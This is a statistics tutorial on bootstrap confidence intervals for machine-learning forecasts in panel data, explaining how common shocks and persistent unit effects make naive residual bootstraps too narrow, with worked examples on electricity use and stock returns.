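# Bootstrap confidence intervals for machine-learning forecasts when errors share common shocks or persist over time

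## What a bootstrap interval for a forecast measures

The bootstrap estimates how much a calculated result would have changed if chance had supplied different data. An analyst generates many artificial data sets that resemble the real one, repeats the whole calculation on each, and measures how far the results spread. Statisticians have used the method since the late 1970s on averages, medians and regression coefficients. For a machine-learning forecast, it gives a range instead of a single number, so a grid operator or fund manager can see whether a forecast of 16 might as easily have been 14 or 18.

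The artificial data have to vary as the real data do, which is difficult to achieve in forecasting. Many forecasts use data that follow a large number of units through time, such as thousands of firms month by month or every electricity meter in a city. One event can affect most of the units at once, and a disturbance in one month can persist into the next. The standard bootstraps do not reproduce either pattern.

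### A forecast and the ranges around it

A regression forecast rests on the model

$$y = g(x) + e.$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $x$ is one or more predictors that the analyst knows at the forecast date, and $g$ is an unknown function that a machine-learning method learns from past data. The error $e$ is the part of the outcome that the predictors do not explain, and it averages zero at every value of $x$. So $g(x)$ is the conditional mean, the expected outcome given $x$.

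Take a household whose electricity use rises as the weather cools. Each Sunday the weather service forecasts how many degrees below 15 °C the coming week will be ($x$), and at the end of the week the meter shows the average daily use in kilowatt-hours ($y$). Five weeks of an invented autumn give these numbers:

| Week | Degrees below 15 °C ($x$) | Daily use ($y$) | Fitted line ($4 + 2x$) | Residual |
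| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 14 | −1 |

The least-squares line is $\hat g(x) = 4 + 2x$, where the hat marks an estimate. The residuals, outcome minus fitted value, estimate the unobserved errors. If the service expects a week six degrees below 15 °C, the forecast is $\hat g(6) = 16$ kilowatt-hours a day.

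Two ranges can surround that 16. A confidence interval is a range for $g(6)$, the household's average use over all weeks that cold. It reflects only estimation error, which arises because a different five weeks of data would have given a different line. A prediction interval is a range for next week's actual use, and it is wider because it also allows for next week's own error. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) makes the same distinction for neural networks. Which one an analyst needs depends on the decision. An investor needs the confidence interval to judge whether a stock's expected return is above zero, and the prediction interval to judge how much money they could lose next month.

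Intervals for the conditional mean and intervals for the outcome are both judged by coverage, which is how often, over repeated samples, an interval contains its target. If a thousand analysts each drew a fresh sample and computed a 95% interval the same way, about 950 of the intervals should contain the target. An interval for the conditional mean can have exactly the right coverage of that mean and still miss the actual outcome most of the time.

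One household is rarely the whole data set. Monthly readings from every flat in an apartment building over two years form a panel, meaning data on the same $N$ units in each of $T$ periods. The model then becomes

$$y_{i,t} = g(x_{i,t-1}) + e_{i,t}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N,\quad t = 1,\dots,T,$$

with the predictors one period older than the outcome, because the analyst must have them in hand first. Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025), in *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, apply this model to stocks. Their outcome is a stock's return above the risk-free interest rate, and their predictors are characteristics of the stock such as its momentum and volatility. They study the pooled estimator, which fits one function to all $N \times T$ observations together:

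$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal G} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(y_{i,t} - g(x_{i,t-1})\bigr)^2 .$$

The class $\mathcal G$ contains the functions that the method can choose from, for instance all neural networks with a given number of layers and neurons. The forecast for unit $i$ is the fitted function evaluated at that unit's newest predictors, $\hat g(x_{i,T})$, and the forecast for a portfolio is the weighted sum of its stocks' forecasts.

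### The bootstrap principle

A confidence interval depends on how far $\hat g(6)$ tends to fall from $g(6)$. The analyst does not know $g$ and has only one sample. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed using the sample in place of the population it came from. Suppose 30 of 100 people in a survey answer yes. The bootstrap draws 100 answers at random from those 100, with replacement, so each draw has a 0.3 probability of being a yes. The share of yeses in such a resample has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 100}$, or about 4.6 percentage points, the same as the textbook formula gives. The bootstrap is more useful for harder quantities such as the median. The older jackknife method, which recomputes a statistic with one observation left out at a time, gives an unreliable estimate of the median's variance however large the sample. Efron showed that the bootstrap estimates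 this variance accurately in large samples.

For a forecast, the fitted model takes the place of the truth:

1. Fit the model to the real data, and keep the forecast $\hat g(x_{\text{new}})$ and the residuals.
2. Generate an artificial data set from the fitted model.
3. Refit the model to the artificial data by the same procedure, and forecast again at the same $x_{\text{new}}$. Call the result $\hat g^*(x_{\text{new}})$.
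4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. Find the distance $q$ that 95% of the gaps $|\hat g^*(x_{\text{new}}) - \hat g(x_{\text{new}})|$ do not exceed. The interval is $\hat g(x_{\text{new}}) \pm q$.

In the artificial world the truth is $\hat g$, which the analyst knows, so the analyst can measure the error of every refit. The bootstrap assumes that $\hat g^*$ differs from $\hat g$ by about as much as $\hat g$ differs from $g$. For this to hold, the simulation "must reflect the relevant features of the stochastic model" behind the data (Freedman, 1981, *Bootstrapping Regression Models*). Most of the trouble with panel forecasts comes from violating this condition in the second step.

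The other drawback is computing time. Efron noted that the bootstrap multiplies the time of the original calculation by about the number of resamples, and put the cost of a thousand resamples of a small classification problem at $4.00 on Stanford's mainframe. For a neural network, a thousand resamples require training the network a thousand times.

### Three ways to generate the data

Efron's paper already contained a recipe for regression, now called the residual bootstrap, and Freedman proved that it works for linear models. The analyst keeps every $x_i$ in place and gives each observation an error drawn at random, with replacement, from the full set of residuals:

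$$y_i^* = \hat g(x_i) + \hat e_i^*, \qquad \hat e_i^* \text{ drawn from } \{\hat e_1,\dots,\hat e_n\}.$$

For the household, suppose the five draws pick the residuals of weeks 3, 1, 5, 2 and 3. The next table shows the new outcomes. The refit is easy to do by hand because a straight-line forecast is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the second column gives the weights for a forecast at $x = 6$. (With the real outcomes, the forecast is $-0.4 \times 7 - 0.1 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 13 + 0.8 \times 13 = 16$.) A neural network has no such fixed weights, so the analyst has to train it again on the new outcomes.

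| Week | Weight in forecast | New error, residual bootstrap | New use, residual bootstrap | New error, wild bootstrap | New use, wild bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.4 | +2 | 8 | +1 | 7 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +1 | 9 | +3 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 9 | −2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −3 | 9 | +1 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.8 | +2 | 16 | +1 | 15 |
| Refitted forecast | | | 15.0 | | 16.2 |

This resample changes the forecast from 16 to 15. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ equally likely sets of draws, and the forecast's standard deviation across them is $\sqrt{1.1 \times 3.2} \approx 1.88$, where 1.1 is the sum of the squared weights and 3.2 is the average squared residual. The usual regression formula gives 2.42 because it divides the sum of squared residuals by three (five observations minus two fitted coefficients) instead of five. The difference shrinks as the sample grows.

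The residual bootstrap can assign any residual to any week, so it is valid only if the errors are independent and all have the same distribution. It also holds the predictors fixed. Freedman's example of a suitable use is precision weighing in a laboratory, where measurement error is the basic source of uncertainty. Freedman also notes that residuals that do not average zero need centring before they are resampled, or the method usually fails. Residuals from a least-squares line with an intercept always average zero, but those from a neural network whose training stopped early may not.

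The pairs bootstrap draws whole rows, each predictor together with its outcome:

$$(x_i^*, y_i^*) \text{ drawn from } \{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\}.$$

This version treats the sample itself as the population and does not use the fitted model to generate data. If the draws pick weeks 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the new line has a slope of 1.5 and the forecast is 14.9. Freedman recommends it when the rows are a random sample from some population and the size of the error may depend on $x$, since shuffling the residuals would destroy that link. The rows must still be independent. Efron noted that the jackknife, which treats each row as a unit, loses efficiency when the errors share one distribution, and the same reasoning applies to resampled rows. With only five weeks of data, five of the 3,125 possible resamples repeat a single week five times and do not determine a line.

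The wild bootstrap arrived in the 1980s as an answer to errors of unequal size. Wu (1986), in *Jackknife, Bootstrap and Other Resampling Methods in Regression Analysis*, proposed a general way of resampling residuals. According to Davidson and Flachaire (2007), in *The Wild Bootstrap, Tamed at Last*, Liu then developed the method in 1988 from suggestions by Wu and Beran, and Mammen extended the theory in 1993. Each residual stays where it is, and the analyst multiplies it by a random number $\eta_i$, the multiplier:

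$$y_i^* = \hat g(x_i) + \hat e_i\,\eta_i, \qquad \mathbb E(\eta_i) = 0,\quad \mathrm{Var}(\eta_i) = 1.$$

The simplest multiplier is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Liao and colleagues draw theirs from a normal distribution. Mammen's popular choice is −0.618 with probability 0.724 and 1.618 otherwise, which also preserves skewness in the errors. Davidson and Flachaire found that the ±1 multiplier performed best of those they studied, even with skewed errors.

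With coin tosses, the household has only 32 possible resamples, few enough to list. The last two columns of the table show one of them, in which the errors in weeks 2, 3 and 5 change sign and the forecast is 16.2. In 30 of the 32, the refitted forecast lies within 1.8 of 16, so the range from 14.2 to 17.8 is a 94% interval, as close to 95% as 32 cases allow. The standard deviation is 1.14, well below the residual bootstrap's 1.88, mainly because of the large error in week 2 (−3). The wild bootstrap keeps that error in week 2, which has a weight of only −0.1 in the forecast, while the residual bootstrap can move it to week 5, which has a weight of 0.8. Which standard deviation is better depends on whether errors that large occur only in weeks like the second or could occur in any week, and five observations are too few to tell.

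The wild bootstrap got its name because it estimates a whole error distribution from one residual, which sounds rash. Mammen explains in *Bootstrap, Wild Bootstrap and Generalized Bootstrap* that it works because an estimate depends on averages of many errors, so the method only has to get the distribution of those averages right. The errors may therefore differ in variance from one observation to the next, but they must be independent.

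### When the errors are linked

All three recipes make a separate random draw for every observation. This is harmless if the errors are independent, but in the apartment building they are not. If the weather service misses a cold snap, every meter in the building runs high that week. This is a common shock, a random influence that affects all or most units in the same period. If one family throws a party, only its own meter runs high, which is an idiosyncratic error, unrelated to the neighbours' errors. If a relative stays with the family for a month, its meter runs high for four weeks in a row, and its errors are correlated over time.

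As Liao and colleagues point out, the errors of two stocks move together because both stocks are exposed to the same market-wide risks. A bootstrap that draws each stock's error separately can give one stock a positive error and another a negative one in the same month, and these errors largely cancel when the model averages over thousands of stocks. In a real month the shared errors would add up, so the refitted forecasts vary too little and the interval is too narrow.

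Newer methods can make the same assumption. *Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators, to produce the artificial outcomes. This lets the errors take almost any shape at each value of the predictors. But the method's theory still assumes independent observations, and modeling each error more flexibly does not account for links between errors.

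### What else can move a neural-network forecast

The sampled errors are only one reason why a trained network could have given a different forecast. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, split the gap between a network's forecast and the true conditional mean into three parts:

$$\hat g - g = \underbrace{(\hat g - \bar g)}_{\text{training randomness}} + \underbrace{(\bar g - g^\circ)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{(g^\circ - g)}_{\text{approximation}} .$$

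Here $\bar g$ is the forecast averaged over all the randomness of training on the same data, and $g^\circ$ is what that average would approach with unlimited data. Noise in the future outcome is separate and belongs in a prediction interval.

The data part comes from the errors and the predictors that happened to occur in the sample. All three bootstraps can reproduce the effect of the errors as long as the artificial errors are linked in the same way as the real ones. The predictors could also have been different, since another decade of stock data would have contained different firms with different characteristics. The pairs bootstrap varies the predictors along with the outcomes, whereas the residual and wild bootstraps hold them fixed. All three keep $x_{\text{new}}$ fixed, since the analyst already knows it when making the forecast.

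Training randomness comes from the network's random starting weights and the random order in which training uses the data, so two runs on identical data give different forecasts. A bootstrap interval captures this randomness only to the extent that each refit draws new starting weights and a new data order. A refit that starts from the already trained network leaves most of it out.

Tuning is a source of uncertainty that is easy to overlook. Before the final fit, an analyst usually tries several network sizes, learning rates and training lengths and keeps whichever combination does best on held-out data. Another sample might have favoured a different combination. If every refit reuses the winning settings, the interval describes the forecast's uncertainty under those settings alone. To include the uncertainty from tuning, the analyst would have to repeat the search on each artificial data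 set, which multiplies an already heavy computation.

The approximation part, or approximation bias, is the gap between the true function and the best function the model class can represent. Suppose the household's heaters reach full power at about five degrees below 15 °C, so use stops rising there. A straight line then forecasts too much use at six degrees below, and more weeks of data from the same range will not fix this. The residual and wild bootstraps cannot detect the bias because they generate data from the fitted line, which a straight line fits without bias. The pairs bootstrap resamples the real rows, but its refits are also straight lines, and they scatter around the original line. All three intervals therefore centre on 16 even if the truth is 14. Huang and colleagues argue that this bias is usually negligible for very wide networks, because they can approximate almost any function.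 It can matter for networks of ordinary size. In the simulations of *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024), intervals that allowed for the network's bias did better than several bootstrap intervals on both coverage and length.

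## Finding the dominant source of uncertainty

A short calculation before resampling shows which kind of error contributes most to the variance of a pooled forecast. In a large panel, one kind usually accounts for nearly all of that variance, and the bootstrap has to reproduce that kind.

### The variance of a pooled mean

The simplest pooled model forecasts one number for every unit and period, and least squares then picks the average of all $N \times T$ outcomes. Suppose each outcome has four parts:

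$$y_{i,t} = \mu + c_t + a_i + u_{i,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the true mean, and $c_t$ is a common shock that adds the same amount to every unit's outcome in period $t$. The persistent unit effect $a_i$ is a lasting difference between one unit and the rest, such as the extra electricity that a badly insulated flat uses every month. The idiosyncratic error $u_{i,t}$ affects one unit in one period. All three average zero, all the draws are independent, and their variances are $\sigma_c^2$, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$. The error of the pooled mean is then

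$$\bar y - \mu = \frac1T\sum_{t} c_t + \frac1N\sum_{i} a_i + \frac1{NT}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} u_{i,t}.$$

A common shock appears in $N$ outcomes with the same value, so averaging over units does nothing to it. Only the shocks of other periods can offset it. In the same way, a unit effect appears in all $T$ of that unit's outcomes, and only other units can offset it. The average of $n$ independent draws has $1/n$ of the variance of a single draw, so

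$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{NT}.$$

The largest term determines the resampling unit, the group of observations that the bootstrap draws together or gives the same multiplier. The analyst should resample whole periods if the common term is largest, and whole units, each with its full history, if the unit term is largest. Resampling single observations is safe only when the idiosyncratic term is largest.

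This example uses a panel of $N = 500$ stocks over $T = 240$ months, the dimensions in Liao and colleagues' simulations. The error in a stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so its variance is 100. Common shocks account for half of this variance ($\rho = 0.5$), and there are no unit effects. The variance of the pooled mean is $50/240 + 50/120{,}000 = 0.2083 + 0.0004$, so its standard error is about 0.46 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean monthly return extends 0.9 points to either side.

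Increasing the number of stocks from 500 to 5,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.457 to 0.456, whereas another twenty years of data on the original 500 would reduce it to 0.32. Even a small common share can have this effect, because the common term exceeds the idiosyncratic term once $\rho$ is greater than $1/(N+1)$, which is 0.2% for 500 stocks.

Unit effects can change which source of uncertainty dominates. The last two panels in the next table have the same mix of errors, with 5% of the variance from common shocks, 20% from unit effects and 75% from idiosyncratic errors. The total variance is 100 in every row.

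| Panel | Common term | Unit term | Idiosyncratic term | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 stocks, 240 months | 0.2083 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.46 |
| 3,000 units, 40 periods | 0.1250 | 0.0067 | 0.0006 | 0.36 |
| 50 units, 400 periods | 0.0125 | 0.4000 | 0.0038 | 0.65 |

With 3,000 units and 40 periods, common shocks produce 94% of the variance of the mean error, although they account for 5% of the variance of each individual error. With 50 units and 400 periods, unit effects produce 96% of the variance of the mean error. Common shocks and unit effects contribute equally when $N/T = \sigma_a^2/\sigma_c^2$, which in this example means four times as many units as periods.

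*Simple Formulas for Standard Errors that Cluster by Both Firm and Time* (Thompson, 2009) also shows by counting that, all else equal, the dimension with fewer members matters more. A panel of 1,000 firms over 10 years has 10,000 observations. If firms in the same year are linked, the analyst can treat only 10 groups as independent, one for each year. If each firm's observations are linked over time, there are 1,000 such groups, one for each firm. The calculation should also include the variances, because they often differ between the two dimensions.

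Real panels also have gaps, because firms list and delist. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derives the variance for any pattern of missing observations. The common term keeps its form if the analyst replaces $T$ with an effective number of periods,

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_t n_t^2},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of observations in period $t$ and $n$ is the total. If half of a 240-month sample falls in the last 60 months because more firms were listed by then, the effective number of months is 180. An effective number of units follows in the same way. With more than two crossed dimensions, say firms, months and countries, the variance gains further terms of the same kind, as *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) proves.

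### From the mean to a forecast

A linear forecast is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so its error is a weighted sum of their errors. The pooled mean gives every error the same weight, $1/(NT)$, but the weights vary when the forecast depends on predictors. For example, a forecast of how much high-momentum stocks will outperform low-momentum stocks gives the first group positive weights and the second group negative weights, so a shock that lifts every stock by the same amount cancels out.

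Petersen (2009), in *Estimating Standard Errors in Finance Panel Data Sets*, gives the exact formula for the slope on a single predictor when both the predictor and the error contain persistent firm effects:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_x^2\,NT}\,\bigl[1 + (T-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the predictor and the error, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_e$ are the fractions of them that come from firm effects. The fraction in front of the brackets is the usual formula for independent errors, so the term in brackets shows how far off that formula is. Firm effects make the formula wrong only if both $\rho_x$ and $\rho_e$ differ from zero. Petersen simulated 500 firms over ten years. When firm effects made up 75% of the error variance but none of the predictor's variance, the usual formula correctly gave a standard error of 0.028.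 When they made up 75% of both variances, the formula still gave 0.028, but the true standard error was 0.070.

For common shocks, the roles of firms and months swap, and the factor becomes $1 + (N-1)\rho_x\rho_e$, where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_e$ are now the shares of variance in the predictor and the error that are common to all firms in a month. In the panel of 500 stocks, an interest rate has the same value for every stock in a month, so $\rho_x = 1$ and the factor is 250. If a tenth of a predictor's variance is common, the factor is 26, and the true standard error is five times what the usual formula gives. If the predictor varies independently from stock to stock, the factor is 1.

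Stock characteristics mostly differ between firms within a month, as in this harmless case, but market-wide shocks can still affect forecasts based on them because the shocks do not move every stock equally. Liao and colleagues model each stock's exposure to the shocks as a function of the same characteristics that the network uses as predictors. Two stocks with similar momentum then have similar exposures, so their errors rise and fall together, and the shocks that hit high-momentum stocks in the sample carry over into the forecast for such stocks. Under this model, the error of a pooled network's forecast shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ however many stocks there are, just as the error of the pooled mean does.

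Ideally, the analyst should apply the variance calculation to weighted errors. For a neural network, the weights can come from a linear regression on the same predictors, which takes little compute. The unweighted residuals are a good starting point.

### Estimating the three terms from residuals

The analyst does not know the three variances but can estimate them from the residuals of the fitted model:

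1. Average the residuals of all units in each period, and compute the variance of these averages across periods, $V_{\text{period}}$.
2. Average the residuals of each unit over time, and compute the variance of these averages across units, $V_{\text{unit}}$.
3. Subtract from each residual its period average and its unit average, and add back the overall average. The variance of what remains, $V_{\text{rest}}$, estimates $\sigma_u^2$.
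4. Remove the idiosyncratic noise that survives in the averages: $\hat\sigma_c^2 = V_{\text{period}} - V_{\text{rest}}/N$ and $\hat\sigma_a^2 = V_{\text{unit}} - V_{\text{rest}}/T$. Set a negative result to zero.

Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, apply this method to linear regression, using the product of predictor and residual instead of the residual. They also add terms for shocks that persist over time and for units near each other.

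In the panel of 500 stocks, the period averages have a variance of about $50 + 50/500 = 50.1$. Independent errors would give only $100/500 = 0.2$, so the common shocks are obvious. They are less obvious in the panel with 50 units and 400 periods, where the period averages have a variance of 6.5, against 2 under independence. Step 4 gives a common variance of $6.5 - 75/50 = 5$. The unit averages have a variance of about 20.2, and subtracting $75/400$ leaves 20 for the unit effects. The analyst then divides the common variance of 5 by the 400 periods and the unit variance of 20 by the 50 units.

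Variance estimates are imprecise when there are few periods. If the shocks are normal, a variance computed from 40 period averages has a standard error of about 23% of its value, and one computed from 10 averages has a standard error of about 47%. This imprecision seldom changes which term is largest when one is ten times the others, but it does change the width of the interval. Thompson recommends having at least 25 firms and 25 periods before relying on standard errors clustered by both firm and period.

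Allowing for every kind of link at once can make standard errors noisier. Thompson simulated 100 independent observations (10 firms over 10 periods), which needed no correction. Standard errors that allowed for links along one dimension varied nearly twice as much across simulations as uncorrected ones, and those that allowed for both dimensions and persistent common shocks varied two and a half times as much. Noisy standard errors are sometimes far too small, which produces false findings.

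The formula for the common term also assumes that one period's shock is unrelated to the next. To check this, the analyst computes the correlation between each period average and the one before it. With 240 unrelated months, this correlation would fall between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of samples. A clearly positive value means that $\sigma_c^2/T$ understates the common term, because neighbouring periods repeat part of the same shock. In data on 727 firms from 1981 to 2001, Chiang, Hansen and Sasaki (2022, *Standard Errors for Two-Way Clustering with Serially Correlated Time Effects*) found year-to-year correlations of 0.43 in the year effects for research spending stock and 0.47 in those for market value, both measured relative to other assets. In short panels, a low estimate is weak evidence that the shocks are unrelated, because such estimates are biased towards zero when the true correlation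 is positive. Thompson's simulations suggest that a correction for persistence needs 50 to 100 periods.

### Formal tests of dependence

The standard formal check is Pesaran's CD test, short for cross-section dependence. For every pair of units, the analyst computes the correlation over time between the two residual series, and the test scales up the average of these correlations, $\bar\rho$. Juodis and Reese (2018), in *The Incidental Parameters Problem in Testing for Remaining Cross-section Correlation*, give the formula:

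$$CD = \sqrt{\frac{T\,N(N-1)}{2}}\;\bar\rho .$$

If the units are independent, or only near neighbours are linked, the CD statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large panels. A value beyond ±1.96 rejects independence at the 5% level. *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects* (Ditzen and Karavias, 2025) describes the alternative as strong dependence, which arises from shocks that reach all units. Analysts can apply the test to raw data or residuals.

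The test can reject even when common shocks are not the dominant source of uncertainty. With 500 stocks and 240 months, the square root in the statistic is about 5,470, so an average correlation of 0.0004 is enough to reject. The size of the statistic is more informative. When all errors have the same variance and there are no unit effects, the variance of the pooled mean is $1 + (N-1)\bar\rho \approx 1 + CD\sqrt{2/T}$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With 240 months, a CD of 2 raises the standard error by 9% and a CD of 33 doubles it. The 500 stocks with a common share of 0.5 have a CD of about 2,700. The test does not detect unit effects, because correlations over time are computed after subtracting each series' average.

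The test can also miss shocks that push some units up and others down. A rise in interest rates might help banks and hurt builders, so the correlations between pairs of firms have different signs and partly cancel in the average. *Extension of the Lagrange multiplier test for error cross-section independence* (2021) reports a loss of power in simulations where exposures to the shock average zero. Period averages miss these shocks for the same reason. This doesn't matter for a forecast of the average firm, where the shocks also cancel, but it does for a forecast of a portfolio of banks. Weighting the residuals as the forecast does, before averaging them by period, reveals the shock.

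### Residuals that hide the shocks

All of these checks use residuals, and a model that fits too closely has residuals that are smaller and less correlated than the true errors. In the extreme case, a model with a separate intercept for every month absorbs the common shocks, so each month's residuals sum to exactly zero and the estimated common variance is zero however large the shocks were. Juodis and Reese show that the CD test also fails. Residuals that sum to zero must be negatively correlated on average, so when the idiosyncratic errors are independent, CD is close to $-\sqrt{T/2}$. With 240 months that is about −11, which strongly rejects independence even though the idiosyncratic errors are independent. They correct the test by giving units random weights of +1 or −1, and *How to Detect Network Dependence in Latent Factor Models?* (2021) offers a bias correction for residuals from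 models with estimated common factors.

A neural network can fit the common shocks even without month intercepts. If its predictors include a series with one value for the whole market each month, such as an interest rate, a flexible network can learn a separate level for each month. Characteristics that change slowly, such as firm size, can likewise identify individual firms and let the network fit their unit effects. The usual correction for the number of parameters does not protect against this, because a network could memorise all 240 common shocks in the 120,000 observations with only 240 parameters, or 0.2% of the number of observations.

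The analyst should compute the residuals on whole periods held out of training. For example, the analyst can train on the first fifteen years and take residuals from the last five. Holding out random observations does not work, because the network can learn a month's shock from the other stocks of that month that remain in the training data. To check for unit effects, the analyst should hold out whole units in the same way. Held-out residuals also contain the network's estimation error, so they overstate the variances somewhat, but a slightly wide interval does less harm than one that omits the main source of uncertainty.

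### Which units the forecast is about

The unit term belongs in the calculation only if the sample is used to draw conclusions about other units. Suppose a utility has meters in 50 buildings over 400 weeks, with the variances in the last row of the table. If it wants to forecast average use in buildings it will connect next year, a different sample of 50 would have given a different average, so the unit term stays in and the standard error is 0.65. If it wants to forecast use in the same 50 buildings, their lasting differences are part of what it is forecasting. The unit term then drops out, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.0125 + 0.0038}$, or 0.13. The common term is now the largest, so the utility should resample weeks instead of buildings.

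Many panels fall between these cases. A data set of all listed firms is a complete population in one sense, but an analyst who wants a rule for how firm characteristics relate to returns would treat these firms as one draw from the firms that might have existed. Statisticians call this imagined larger group a superpopulation, and Owen describes the model with random unit effects in these terms. The analyst has no such choice about time periods, because a forecast always concerns a period outside the sample. The shocks of the sample periods are therefore always a source of uncertainty.

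### When no term clearly dominates

The decision rule works best when one term is far larger than the rest. Multiplying the variance of the pooled mean by $NT$ turns its terms into $N\sigma_c^2$, $T\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$, which are easier to compare. For the 500 stocks they are 25,000, zero and 50. For a panel with 50 units and 40 periods, where the common and unit components each make up 1% of a total variance of 100, they are 50, 40 and 98. Resampling whole periods in this panel would miss the unit term, which is about a fifth of the variance of the pooled mean.

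Menzel (2017), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, proved that when errors are linked both within units and within periods, no procedure estimates the distribution of the sample mean equally reliably for every possible data-generating process. The problem arises from interactions in which a common shock affects units differently and their exposures to it average zero. Such an interaction does not show up in the unit or period averages, but it can make the estimate's distribution non-normal.

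Hounyo and Lin sort panels into five regimes according to whether the scaled common and unit terms are very large, negligible or in between, and whether interactions matter. Their bootstrap is valid in four of them. In the fifth, the common or unit term is intermediate in size and interactions matter, and no method is reliable without further assumptions. Researchers cannot always use the data to tell this regime from one of the other four. Care is therefore needed in panels where the links are weak and the exposures differ in sign. A pooled forecast of stock returns is usually far from the fifth regime, because most stocks rise and fall with the market.

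### Which source dominates in different fields

The clearest evidence from finance is Petersen's comparison of White standard errors, which treat observations as independent, with clustered standard errors. Clustering by month sums the products of predictor and residual within each month before squaring, so shocks that firms share add up. If clustering by month gives a larger standard error than White's, the data contain common shocks that matter for that regression, and if clustering by firm does, they contain persistent firm effects.

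For stock returns, common shocks dominate. Petersen predicted returns from characteristics such as the ratio of a firm's book value to its market value, using 844,155 monthly observations from 1968 to 2003. Clustering by month made the standard errors two to four times as large as White standard errors, and the t-statistic on the book-to-market ratio fell from 10.3 to 2.7. Clustering by firm changed the standard errors by at most 4%. The regressions had an intercept for each month, which removes shocks that move all stocks equally. The remaining correlation within each month came from shocks that hit some stocks harder than others, as when a boom favours makers of durable goods. A pooled forecast of the level of returns has no month intercepts, so uniform shocks affect it too.

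In company accounts, persistence within firms can matter much more than shocks common to a year. Petersen regressed firms' debt ratios on their size, age, profits and similar variables, using 24,286 yearly observations from 1965 to 2003. Clustering by firm made the standard errors 3.1 to 3.5 times as large as the White ones for most variables, and the t-statistic on profit margin shrank from −3.1 to −0.9. Clustering by year added little except for one variable. Firm clustering mattered more because firms' debt policies and characteristics change slowly, and year intercepts had already removed the shocks that affected all firms equally. The panel has many more firms than years, so following the advice to look first at the dimension with fewer members would have meant starting with years, the less important source of uncertainty here.

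Both patterns can occur in one model. Thompson predicted the profitability of 434 industries over 43 years. The standard error for an index of industry concentration, which differs greatly between industries and changes little over time, depended on clustering by industry. The standard error for the previous year's market-wide profitability, which is the same for every industry, depended on clustering by year. Forecasts that rely on different predictors could therefore have different dominant sources of uncertainty, even when they come from the same network.

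Errors can also be linked in two directions outside finance. Gu and Yoo (2019) give two examples. Errors in trade flows are linked within a country and within a pair of countries over time, and errors in earnings in neighbouring US counties are linked within a state and along a stretch of state border. In film ratings, the two directions are very unequal. Owen calculated that in a data set of over 100 million Netflix ratings, the average rating shares its customer with about 646 ratings and its film with about 56,200. For the mean rating, this is equivalent to having about 155,000 customers but only 1,800 films of equal weight. The variance between customers would have to be 87 times the variance between films before customers became the larger source of uncertainty.

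## Why the naive residual bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow

The naive residual bootstrap draws or multiplies each residual separately. In the panel of 500 stocks over 240 months, its 95% interval contains the true mean in only about one sample in ten.

### Three standard errors from the same residuals

A panel of three stocks over four months is small enough to check by hand. Suppose an analyst fits a pooled mean and finds these residuals:

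| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock A | +7 | −4 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Stock B | +5 | −3 | +2 | −5 | −1 |
| Stock C | +6 | −5 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| Sum | +18 | −12 | +6 | −12 | 0 |

All three stocks beat the forecast in months 1 and 3 and fell short of it in months 2 and 4, so common shocks make up most of the errors. In a wild bootstrap, the refitted mean differs from the original by the sum of the multiplied residuals, divided by 12. Residuals that share a multiplier are scaled together, so only their total affects the refitted mean. Because the multipliers are independent and have variance 1, the variance of the refitted mean is the sum of the squared totals for each multiplier, divided by $12^2$.

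With one multiplier per observation, each residual is its own total. The twelve squares add up to 224, so the standard error is $\sqrt{224}/12 = 1.25$. With one multiplier per stock, the totals are the row sums. Their squares add up to 2, so the standard error is 0.12. With one multiplier per month, the totals are the column sums. Their squares add up to 648, so the standard error is 2.12.

For any panel, the bootstrap variance of the pooled mean is one of these sums, divided by $(NT)^2$:

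$$\underbrace{\sum_i\sum_t \hat e_{i,t}^{\,2}}_{\text{one per observation}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_t \hat e_{i,t}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{one per unit}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_t\Bigl(\sum_i \hat e_{i,t}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{one per period}}$$

### The three multipliers in the panel of 500 stocks

The 500 stocks have a common variance of 50, an idiosyncratic variance of 50 and no unit effects. The true standard error of their pooled mean is 0.457 percentage points. Each residual contains that month's common shock and the stock's own error, both measured from their sample averages:

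$$\hat e_{i,t} = (c_t - \bar c) + (u_{i,t} - \bar u).$$

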